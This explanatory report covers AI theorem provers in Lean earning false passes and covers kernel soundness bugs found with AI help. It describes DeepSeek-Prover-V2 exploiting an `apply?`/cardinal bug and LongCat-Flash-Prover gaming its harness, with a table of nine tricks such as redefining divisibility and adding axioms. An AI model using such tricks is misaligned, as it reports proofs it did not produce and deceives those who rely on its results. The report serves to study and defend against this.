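The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` assumes that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, is 1/5, and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The answer is 121/25. The Lean version writes the root as 11 to the power 1/4, but in that position Lean treats 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the assumption becomes 1 = 1/5.

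In Rute's thread, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had proved the theorem from this contradiction. Kimina-Prover had not solved it. Zhu pointed out that a single command can finish the proof by simplifying the numbers in the assumption. Neither prover's developers had noticed the mistake, although Harmonic, another AI prover company, had already corrected it in its own version of miniF2F. The Kimina team adopted Zhu's correction the same day.

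### Aristotle and Erdős problem 124

Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, attracted much more attention in November 2025 by proving a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Paul Erdős posed a great many problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open library that contains Lean versions of many of them.

Problem 124 concerns a few numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these numbers, the question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. In the easier version, the powers start with 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, so three ones are available to fill small gaps. In the harder version, the numbers have no common factor and the powers start later, for example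 with 3, 4 and 7. Then 5 and 6 cannot be formed, and a proof must show that such gaps eventually stop.

Someone linked to the announcement in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), another thread on the Lean chat server. Within the hour, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean user, replied that somebody first had to confirm the statement. Buzzard suspected a problem with DeepMind's version and noted that the solution was very short. Later that morning, Bloom explained that there were two versions of the problem. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed the harder one in a 1996 paper, and Erdős alone had posed the easier one in two problem collections in 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier version, which Bloom considered about as hard as a competition problem, and the proof did not appear to help with the harder one.

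Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a misformalization that went unnoticed until an AI found a trivial proof, and write that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. Bloom's account supports a milder description, since the Lean statement matched something Erdős had written. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 and written it down wrongly, but called this speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests that its authors had overlooked it. The proof did not solve the 1996 problem, but the Lean file was a fair translation of a different text.

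### Exploitation, or a correct answer to the question given?

Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may have learned to recognize and exploit faulty statements during reinforcement learning. This is plausible if some training problems had contradictory assumptions, because training would then have rewarded looking for contradictions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict more broadly that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward, but they base this on a fault in a Lean tactic, `apply?`, and not on a wrong statement.

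The proof of the fourth-root problem is weak evidence for such a habit. Simplifying the numbers in an assumption is an ordinary first step on a problem like this, and here it happens to finish the proof. A prover trained only on sound statements could have done the same. Rute also noted that DeepSeek's paper on its first prover describes tests for removing false and vacuous statements. If the company also applied those tests to the training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the model had few opportunities to learn the habit.

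A better experiment would test the same model before and after reinforcement learning on many pairs of statements, one sound and one contradictory. If its success rose much faster on the contradictory statements than on the sound ones, that would suggest it had learned to exploit contradictions. So would a tendency to start sound problems by looking for contradictions. Neither Zhu nor Ammanamanchi and colleagues report such a comparison.

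The case against Aristotle is weaker still. "Exploiting" is the wrong word for what it did, because it proved the theorem it was asked to prove. Bloom accepted the proof as a correct solution to the problem in the file, and the proof does not rely on a contradiction or on an odd convention in Lean.

A wrong statement produces the same false pass whether or not the prover has learned to look for faults. A prover that just attempts the statements it receives will get false passes only on the faulty ones it happens to solve, but one that has learned to search for faults will get better at finding them with further training, including obscure ones that no reviewer has noticed.

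### Provers as detectors of misstatement

Several people were more optimistic, and concluded from these cases that provers are good at finding bad statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite work by Boris Alexeev, who combined ChatGPT with Aristotle to formalize solutions to about ten Erdős problems. In the process, the AI systems exposed a missing assumption in problem 56 and a wrong variable in problem 480 (m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0). In Nguyễn's thread, Myers proposed running AI systems on everything in Formal Conjectures and publishing their successes, their failures and the misstatements they reveal.

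A wrong formal statement is easiest to catch when the mistake makes it suspiciously easy to prove or refute, and when somebody reads the result. Buzzard and Bloom looked closely at problem 124 because people cared about it. In reinforcement learning, a script collects thousands of accepted proofs, and nobody reads most of them. A statement that is slightly too weak but still difficult is also hard to catch, because its proof is long and looks like a real success.

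A proof can be evidence that the formal statement is right. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. Xena considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be trivially true.

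### Choosing the statement in advance

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried to settle such questions before testing any models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes Epoch's benchmark of 68 Lean conjectures from 65 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026. Fifty statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each of them with the original problem. Bloom chose the statement that best represented the problem when Formal Conjectures had several, and usually chose the hardest question when Erdős's wording allowed more than one. Under that rule, a problem like 124 would probably have entered the benchmark in its harder form.

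An earlier experiment shows why the choice matters. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, and it resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the problems unambiguously resolved. The answer to problem 741, for example, depends on what "density" means. A set's density is the value that its share of the whole numbers up to N approaches as N grows. If the share keeps fluctuating, mathematicians can use the upper density, based on its recurring highs, or the lower density, based on its recurring lows. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version remains open. For problem 138, the agent resolved only a variant.

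Epoch AI's benchmark accepts either a proof of a conjecture or a proof of its negation, so a false conjecture does not lower the score as it would in miniF2F. But this rule makes misstatements more dangerous, because a missing assumption can make a hard conjecture easy to disprove. If the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem were in the benchmark, a model could score a point by giving three zeros as a counterexample. Epoch AI runs comparator on every submission, but comparator cannot detect a mistake in the trusted statement.

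Reading the solutions is another check. In the scored run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, and Bloom wrote an informal explanation of each solution. One solution refutes a 1931 conjecture about sets of n positive integers in which different subsets always have different sums. Erdős had asked whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that, for arbitrarily large n, the largest member can be smaller than any such fraction, so the disproof does not depend on a special case like n = 0. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October.

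### The Lean files in OpenAI's release

OpenAI published its October 2026 manuscripts without a comparable independent review of the Lean statements. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said that the company was sharing Lean formalizations of many of the proofs and would add more later. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math*, a review by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

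According to Xena's post from November, around 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the main theorem of the paper. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement, but not the full conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

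These files are false passes only if somebody counts them as proofs of the main theorems. OpenAI never claimed that they were, and Xena suspects that the company published before some formalizations were complete. But readers can easily mistake them for such proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, puts a "Lean" badge on every group of papers with a formalization and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results could have issues. In papers like 194, the main theorem is one of those unformalized results, even though the paper comes with Lean code.

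The remaining statements are harder to check the more new definitions they need. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so there is little room for a mistake. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of new code when Xena described it, because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions.

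## How did trained provers score without a valid proof?

In most of the earlier cases, Lean had checked a valid proof, though sometimes of the wrong statement. Two AI provers, trained with reinforcement learning by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Meituan, got credit for files that did not prove the statement in the task. Nobody had asked either model to look for faults. These cases are the clearest evidence so far of how optimization pressure affects a formal prover.

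### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing error message

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if Lean verified a proof and 0 otherwise (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025). Each round used 256 problems with 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 attempts. In an earlier stage, the developers added accepted proofs to the data used to train the next version of the model. An invalid proof that passed the check could influence the model in either stage.

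The first version of the paper reported a surprising result on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. The small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not, using a terse mode in which it writes Lean code without first reasoning in words. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems in this mode but only 11 when it reasoned first, while the large model solved 16 in the terse mode. The miniF2F results followed the normal pattern, with the large model doing better than the small one and reasoning helping both. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model's PutnamBench proofs often used library functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and described this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

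In at least some of these proofs, the cardinal numbers kept Lean from reporting a problem. The trick also needed the `apply?` tactic, which people use while they are still working on a proof. It searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a placeholder so that the user can carry on. A finished proof should not contain `apply?`, because a leftover one has the same meaning as `sorry`, as *LeanTree* (2025) points out.

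Lean's front end uses ordinary placeholders for gaps the author left and synthetic placeholders for places where it has already reported an error. It then suppresses later messages that are probably just consequences of that error. In Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, `apply?` inserted a synthetic placeholder without reporting any error. This alone did little harm, because Lean still warned about the placeholder when it added the theorem to its collection of checked results.

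Lean did not get that far because of the cardinal numbers. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, which prevents paradoxes about collections that contain themselves, and cardinal numbers exist at every level. The small model's proofs turned ordinary numbers into cardinals and back without specifying the level. The proof then contained an undetermined level that did not occur in the theorem's statement, and Lean does not add such a theorem. It should have printed an error, but the synthetic placeholder suppressed the message. Lean also did not print its usual warning about the placeholder, because it never added the theorem. The proof kernel never checked the proof, and DeepSeek's harness counted the absence of errors and warnings as a pass.

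Users who tested different releases found the fault in Lean up to version 4.12. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it lasted until 4.20, but they may have confused it with a different bug in 4.19, in which `#print axioms` reported no axioms for a theorem that Lean had rejected. The later bug can't have affected DeepSeek's results, which came from 4.9.

### How the Lean community found out

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread that began on the day of the release, users of the Lean chat server worked out what had happened. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Rute agreed that something was wrong, since the proof didn't use most of the theorem's assumptions. The samples were the small model's solutions to Putnam competition problems A4 from 2005 and B4 from 2007.

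Pietro Monticone soon found a third case among DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F. The problem is to show that if n nonnegative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n, which follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The file included that inequality as an intermediate step but had `apply?` in place of its proof, so the entire hard part of the problem was left unproved.

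The lack of an error from Lean also misled people. Auguste Poiroux ran all the miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.9 and at first reported no issues. Thomas Zhu suspected a fault in the software that passes files to Lean, and thought it a coincidence that the odd use of universes appeared in the same proofs. A day later, Zhu found that Lean 4.9 gave no error in a fresh project either. He took back much of the earlier analysis and concluded that the small model had probably discovered and exploited the bug.

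In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), Rute reviewed the checks DeepSeek could have run. An ordinary build of the file would have succeeded. lean4checker would also have reported no error, because it replays stored theorems and Lean had not stored this one. `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem by reporting an error that no theorem of that name existed. A tool that compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement would also have exposed it.

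Users then rechecked all 439 published miniF2F solutions with a tool of this kind, SafeVerify, which rejected only the inequality proof. DeepSeek sent the 49 PutnamBench solutions behind its headline result to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, and all 49 passed. Tsoukalas lowered the total to 47 because two of the formal statements were much too easy, a problem unrelated to `apply?`.

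The headline results therefore changed very little, but the small model's 13 extra problems did not hold up. In the summer DeepSeek revised its paper, acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and withdrew the inequality proof. According to Rute, the revised paper includes an example of the model exploiting the contradictory assumptions in CombiBench's problem about ubiquitous words.

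A user called GasStationManager inferred from the corrected results that the large model had written the inequality proof, but the original paper suggests otherwise. Of the 222 solutions to miniF2F's validation problems, 220 came from a stage of training in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, outlined proofs and a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the steps. The large model added only two, both to problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and the inequality belongs to a different category. If the proof did come from the stage with the smaller prover, it probably also became training data, because DeepSeek used the validation problems for training and added accepted proofs to the model's examples.

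DeepSeek has not published a training log that shows the trick emerging, but there is strong circumstantial evidence that it emerged during training. Huajian Xin, a co-author who had left DeepSeek, had seen no `apply?` in proofs by the previous version of the prover, and believed both versions used the same method of checking. The detour through cardinal numbers adds nothing to the mathematics, but the bug requires it. A model that had only learned `apply?` from human Lean code would probably not combine the two so often.

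Rute wondered why the model hadn't used `apply?` everywhere, since the tactic could seemingly solve any problem. Leni Aniva guessed that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough for the trick to become dominant. A similar shortcut did become dominant in Meituan's training run.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the text around the theorem

Meituan published its 560-billion-parameter prover in March 2026. Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that around step 80 of reinforcement learning (a step is one update of the model), the share of accepted attempts on the training problems jumped. They investigated and found that the harness, which followed existing open-source practice, checked only that the file compiled and that the theorem's statement matched the task, so the model could change everything else in the file.

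Provers need some of this freedom, because long proofs often require helper lemmas and extra definitions. But a change higher up in the file can alter the meaning of a statement that still looks the same.

Problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition is about a nonempty set S of positive integers. Whenever S contains a number n, it also contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to decide whether S must contain every positive integer. It must, and proving this takes some number theory. But if an earlier line redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, every positive integer counts as a divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so S contains them all as soon as it has one member. The theorem's text matches the task, and the proof kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't establish the result for ordinary divisibility.

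Wang and colleagues identified nine types of false pass by analysing the model's proofs:

| Type | How it works |
|---|---|
| Replaced theorem | A trivial statement takes the place of the original under the same name. |
| Early stop | Lean stops reading the file before it reaches the theorem. |
| Unproven assumption | The file declares an axiom and uses it to prove the theorem. |
| New syntax or commands | Custom code changes how Lean reads the file, or hides errors. |
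| Disabled safety checks | Special markings allow circular reasoning. |
| Added variable | A variable declared for the whole file carries a contradictory assumption. |
| Redefined concept | A familiar name, such as the one for powers, gets a new meaning. |
| False local rule | A standard relation, such as divisibility, gets a false rule within the file. |
| Altered prerequisite | A definition supplied with the problem changes, which makes the problem trivial. |

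They illustrate each type with a version of problem B3, sometimes by imagining a definition that the real problem doesn't contain. They do not report how often the model used each type.

To close the gap, they wrote a program that parses the task and the submission into syntax trees and compares them, including the text around the theorem. They made this check part of the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then tested two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. One was trained to step 100 with the old reward, and the other to step 96 with the repaired reward.

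| Requirement | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The theorem's statement also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax-tree check also finds no tampering | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The first model was trained with the faulty reward. The old harness would have accepted 999 of its proofs, a pass rate of nearly 98%, but 713 of those (71%) failed the stricter check. The old harness would have accepted 702 proofs from the second model, and 203 of those (29%) failed. The first model therefore produced 213 fewer proofs that passed the stricter check, despite scoring much higher on the old harness, so it had probably stopped trying to prove many theorems that were within its reach.

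Replaced statements account for almost none of this. The old harness already compared statements, and only four of the first model's 1,003 compiled files failed that comparison. Training had favoured shortcuts that the harness did not check for.

It is less clear why 29% of the second model's accepted proofs still failed. Its training resumed at step 80, when the shortcuts were already becoming more common, and 16 steps may not have been enough to remove them. The stricter check may also reject some valid proofs, such as one that introduces harmless notation, in which case both 29% and 71% are somewhat too high. But mistaken rejections should affect both models, so they are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them.

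Both companies' results qualify Breitner's remark that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. DeepSeek's small model exploited a bug in Lean's front end. Meituan's model mostly used features of Lean that work as intended but that the harness should have forbidden. Neither case involved a fault in the proof kernel.

### Added axioms and compiled code

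A reader who trusts an ordinary Lean proof relies on the proof kernel and three standard axioms. With a single line, a prover can add to what the reader must trust, and Lean will still report success.

The crudest way to score without a valid proof is to add an axiom. A file can declare the theorem as an axiom and then cite it, or declare a contradictory axiom, from which every theorem in the benchmark follows. In Jiang's thread, Rute recalled that an earlier project, Graph2Tac, had encountered an axiom of this kind that its developers had not thought to check for.

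The tactic `native_decide` enlarges the trusted part less visibly, by making Lean accept a compiled program's answer through an additional axiom. A sample proof outline by Wang and colleagues uses it to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The result is correct, and the kernel could easily have done the calculation itself.

Lean can accept a false claim if the compiled program gives a wrong answer. The compiler may have a bug, or the file may contain an instruction to replace a function, when Lean compiles it, with a faster version that behaves differently. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that compiler bugs and such replacements have both led to proofs of contradictions. Strict tools therefore reject any proof that uses `native_decide`. Oleg Murk found that SafeVerify rejected even a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that used it, so a rejection for this reason doesn't mean the theorem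 is false.

### How common are false passes?

*ProofGate* audits 635 published proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and all passed a check that allows the extra axiom behind `native_decide`. When a stricter check disallowed that axiom, all of DeepSeek's proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina-Prover's (about 6%) failed. Those 11 proofs depend on Lean's compiler, but the audit gives no reason to think that any of the theorems is false.

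This is compatible with the 71% in Meituan's training run, because published proofs, unlike training attempts, have been through a selection. DeepSeek originally released 439 miniF2F solutions and withdrew one, leaving 438, so *ProofGate* probably examined the files after the Lean community had found the false one. The audit also found that Goedel-Prover-V2's "released proofs" for miniF2F were only the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, so outsiders could not check them.

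For *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) generated new proofs and audited every one their harness accepted. They compared two ways of using the same prover without further training. In whole-proof sampling, the model makes independent attempts at the full proof. In tree search, the model first suggests intermediate steps, and the software gives more attempts to the branches that have scored well. Part of that score comes from proofs the harness accepted, so a false pass can change which branches get more attempts.

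The harness looked for compilation errors and the word `sorry`. The researchers then ran `#print axioms` and removed every proof that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost a large share of its solutions to the 659 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
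| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

At 128 attempts, tree search appeared to solve 26 more problems than whole-proof sampling, but 11 of those were false passes. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false passes to the search procedure, and their results support this view, since tree search multiplied false passes and the remaining solutions by similar factors (2.4 and 2.5). However, the counts are small and come from a single run of the benchmark.

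These experiments used Lean 4.15, which no longer has the original `apply?` bug. Lean now stores the theorem and lists `sorryAx` among its axioms. The proofs seem to have passed because the harness searched the source text for the word `sorry`, which doesn't occur in `apply?`. This weaker check let the same model benefit from the trick again, more than a year after the Lean community had explained it.

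The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a small version of Kimina-Prover, although both were tested on the same problems with the same harness. This is further evidence that DeepSeek's model learned to produce such proofs in training. The audit also found none from DeepSeek's model on miniF2F's test problems or on two sets of physics problems. But a list of axioms reveals only one kind of false pass, and `#print axioms` would report nothing unusual if a model redefined divisibility.

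### Which layer was at fault?

Rute at first called the `apply?` fault a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to faults in the proof kernel. He argued that the main mistake was DeepSeek's, because its software never confirmed that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute dropped the term but replied that 99% of Lean users do not run such a separate check.

Under the replacement test, neither a perfect proof kernel nor a perfect specification would have removed the false pass. The kernel never received the theorem, and the trick works regardless of what the theorem states. Either a front end that printed its errors or a scoring script that confirmed the theorem existed would have fixed the problem. The front end and the scoring script both belong to the harness, so Massot and Rute were arguing about two parts of the same layer.

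Meituan's case is also a harness fault, although it looks more like a misformalization because redefining divisibility can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. The task used the correct definition until the model changed it, and a perfect harness would have given the kernel the original statement with its original meaning. An axiom that the model adds is a harness fault for the same reason. If the benchmark's own file contains a false axiom, as in ProverBench, the fault is in the specification, because even a perfect harness would pass that axiom on to the kernel.

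Failures involving `native_decide` are harder to assign to one layer, because the compiler does part of the checker's work. A compiler bug that let a false theorem through would be a failure of both the checker and the harness, because a perfect checker would have rejected the theorem and a harness that banned the tactic would have blocked the proof.

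## Have models found faults in proof kernels themselves?

The DeepSeek and Meituan provers scored without valid proofs, but neither got a false proof past a proof kernel. During 2026, other models repeatedly got false proofs past the kernels of Lean and Rocq, and past separate programs that recheck Lean proofs. People usually demonstrate such a fault by proving False, a statement that has no valid proof. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

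### A search across several kernels

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for faults in several proof kernels. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda and lean4lean check Lean proofs. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro is writing lean4lean in Lean, together with a proof that it follows Lean's logic.

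This was a directed bug search, and Claude had hints from experts. It got more help with some kernels than with others, so the score of seven to zero doesn't measure how much safer Lean is than Rocq.

Lean's clean record did not last. Between July 22 and August 21, its developers fixed eight faults that could allow a proof of False. At least one was probably already there in March, because lean4lean had inherited it in code ported from the official kernel.

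### A leftover variable

Patrick Hulin found the first of the eight with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean fixed it in version 4.32.1 on July 22. The release notes do not include what Hulin asked the model to do.

The bug (issue 14484) concerned free variables, which stand for things introduced partway through a proof, as in "let x be a number". A finished definition must not contain any, because they are undefined outside that proof. In Lean a variable can also stand for a proof, so one left in a definition can act as an unproved assumption. The kernel rejected free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions, but not in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

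To use the bug, an attacker needs metaprogramming, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file, and that code must run in the same process as the kernel, sharing its memory. A malicious program in that position already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so according to the release notes the bug did not create a new line of attack. The bug did not affect comparator.

### The Collatz "disproof"

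The next bug attracted far more attention. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had never found an exception.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in how the official kernel handled nested inductive types.

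An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type also appears inside another type. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, in this case a list type just for trees, and checking it along with the original.

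Types can take parameters. "List", for example, takes the type of its items. A phantom parameter is one that doesn't appear in the data the type stores. For example, a type called "Measurement" might take a unit as its parameter but store only a number. The unit still distinguishes measurements in metres from those in seconds.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type. It then checked that type, but not what the author had supplied for the missing parameters. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression there, roughly like adding a number to a triangle, and use it to derive False. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

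Lean's front end does check these parameters, so nobody could have triggered the bug with an ordinary definition. The exploit used metaprogramming to send its definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected the idea. The kernel should be safe even when the front end is not, and an attacker could also write a compiled file directly or alter the computer's memory.

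### Why a second checker accepted the same proof

Nanoda did not have this bug and did check the phantom parameter. But the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and had an unrelated fault. Lean terms can contain projections, which take one component out of an object, such as the first coordinate of a point. Each projection specifies the name of the type it applies to, and the old nanoda did not verify this name. The phantom parameter in Kumar's proof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and the official kernel never checked.

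Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug, which could also explain the timing. The exploit would be less impressive if the model had read Chen's report, because it would have needed to discover only one of the two faults before combining them.

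Kiran Gopinathan, who had found the lean-zip bugs in April, reduced Kumar's proof to a short derivation of False on July 28 and opened issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. They warned in the release notes that the exploit worked even through comparator. Lean4lean had the bug too. Carneiro's proof about lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura writes that completing that part of the proof would have exposed the mistake.

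*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the design of systems like Lean. Paulson prefers an approach that Robin Milner introduced half a century ago, in which a programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system does not need to store complete proofs. Defenders of stored proofs point out that a second program can recheck them, but Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that the first had missed. He also argues that only systems with stored proofs seem to need so much machinery in the kernel, though he acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

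Paulson's claim about second checkers soon needed qualifying. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reports several more bugs in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. This only partly answers the claim, because the bugs were found by searching for them and not in proofs that anyone had relied on. The complaint about the kernel's size has held up better, since two of the later soundness bugs also involved its machinery for inductive types. In October de Moura wrote that Arthur Adjedj was working on simpler kernels for Lean.

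### What OpenAI's models found next

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for further mistakes with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six changes to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, three fixed soundness bugs and a fourth fixed a possible one. The other two addressed problems not known to affect soundness.

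Only one of the three confirmed bugs could get past comparator. Lean reserves the lowest of its universe levels for propositions and applies special rules there. The bug made the kernel fail to recognize some complicated expressions that could denote this level.

Selsam then reported three more faults, which Lean's developers fixed in version 4.33.1 on August 21. One was in how the kernel reused earlier results. While checking a proof, the kernel repeatedly tests whether two terms are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal terms as equal, but it sometimes misses terms that are equal. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it found and combined them, so if it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without testing that pair.

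Although a and c really are equal, the kernel might have failed to confirm this when checking them alone, so its answer depended on what it had checked earlier. A carefully constructed input used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a recursion rule that did not match its own type, and derived False from the mismatch. According to Lean's release notes for the patch, an OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits, both of which nanoda rejected.

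In another fault, the kernel failed to recognize a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could extract 0 from one proof that "a number exists" and 1 from another, and because the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel had a guard against such extraction, but when it could not determine whether a term was a proposition, it treated the term as not being one and skipped the guard instead of rejecting the term.

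Nanoda also accepted this false proof. The Collatz exploit had needed two unrelated faults to pass both programs, but here a single false proof was enough. Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it.

The last of the three was in Lean's runtime, which the official kernel also uses. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none are left. This 32-bit count could overflow. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to make the runtime free memory that the kernel was still using, and then use that to prove False. Nanoda does not use this runtime, so the attack did not affect it.

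| Fault | Who found it | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator is safe |
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator accepts the false proof; current nanoda rejects it |
| Fault in the module system, which controls what files share | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | Comparator is safe; nanoda catches it |
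| Unrecognized universe of propositions | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | Comparator is vulnerable; nanoda catches it |
| Clash with names the kernel uses internally | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | Comparator is safe; nanoda catches it |
| Equality results that depend on order | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda rejects both exploits |
| Skipped guard on extracting data from proofs | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepts the false proof; lean4lean probably rejects it |
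| Overflowing reference counter | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda is safe |

People were searching Lean's kernel much harder during the month in which these eight faults were found, using models with skills few Lean users have, so the count does not show that the kernel had become worse. An ordinary mathematical project was unlikely to run into these bugs. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, Selsam's last three findings need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source.

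### Where does the proof kernel end?

People sometimes disagree about whether a fault belongs to the kernel. In January, Hanson (2026) started an argument about this in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* with a short Lean file that "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson worked out the trick partly from simpler ones that use native evaluation, and did not mention any help from AI.

The file places a malformed number in Lean's memory. According to the kernel's fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, this number is neither greater than 2⁶³ − 1 nor less than or equal to it. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction. `#print axioms` lists only one of Lean's standard axioms, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the file.

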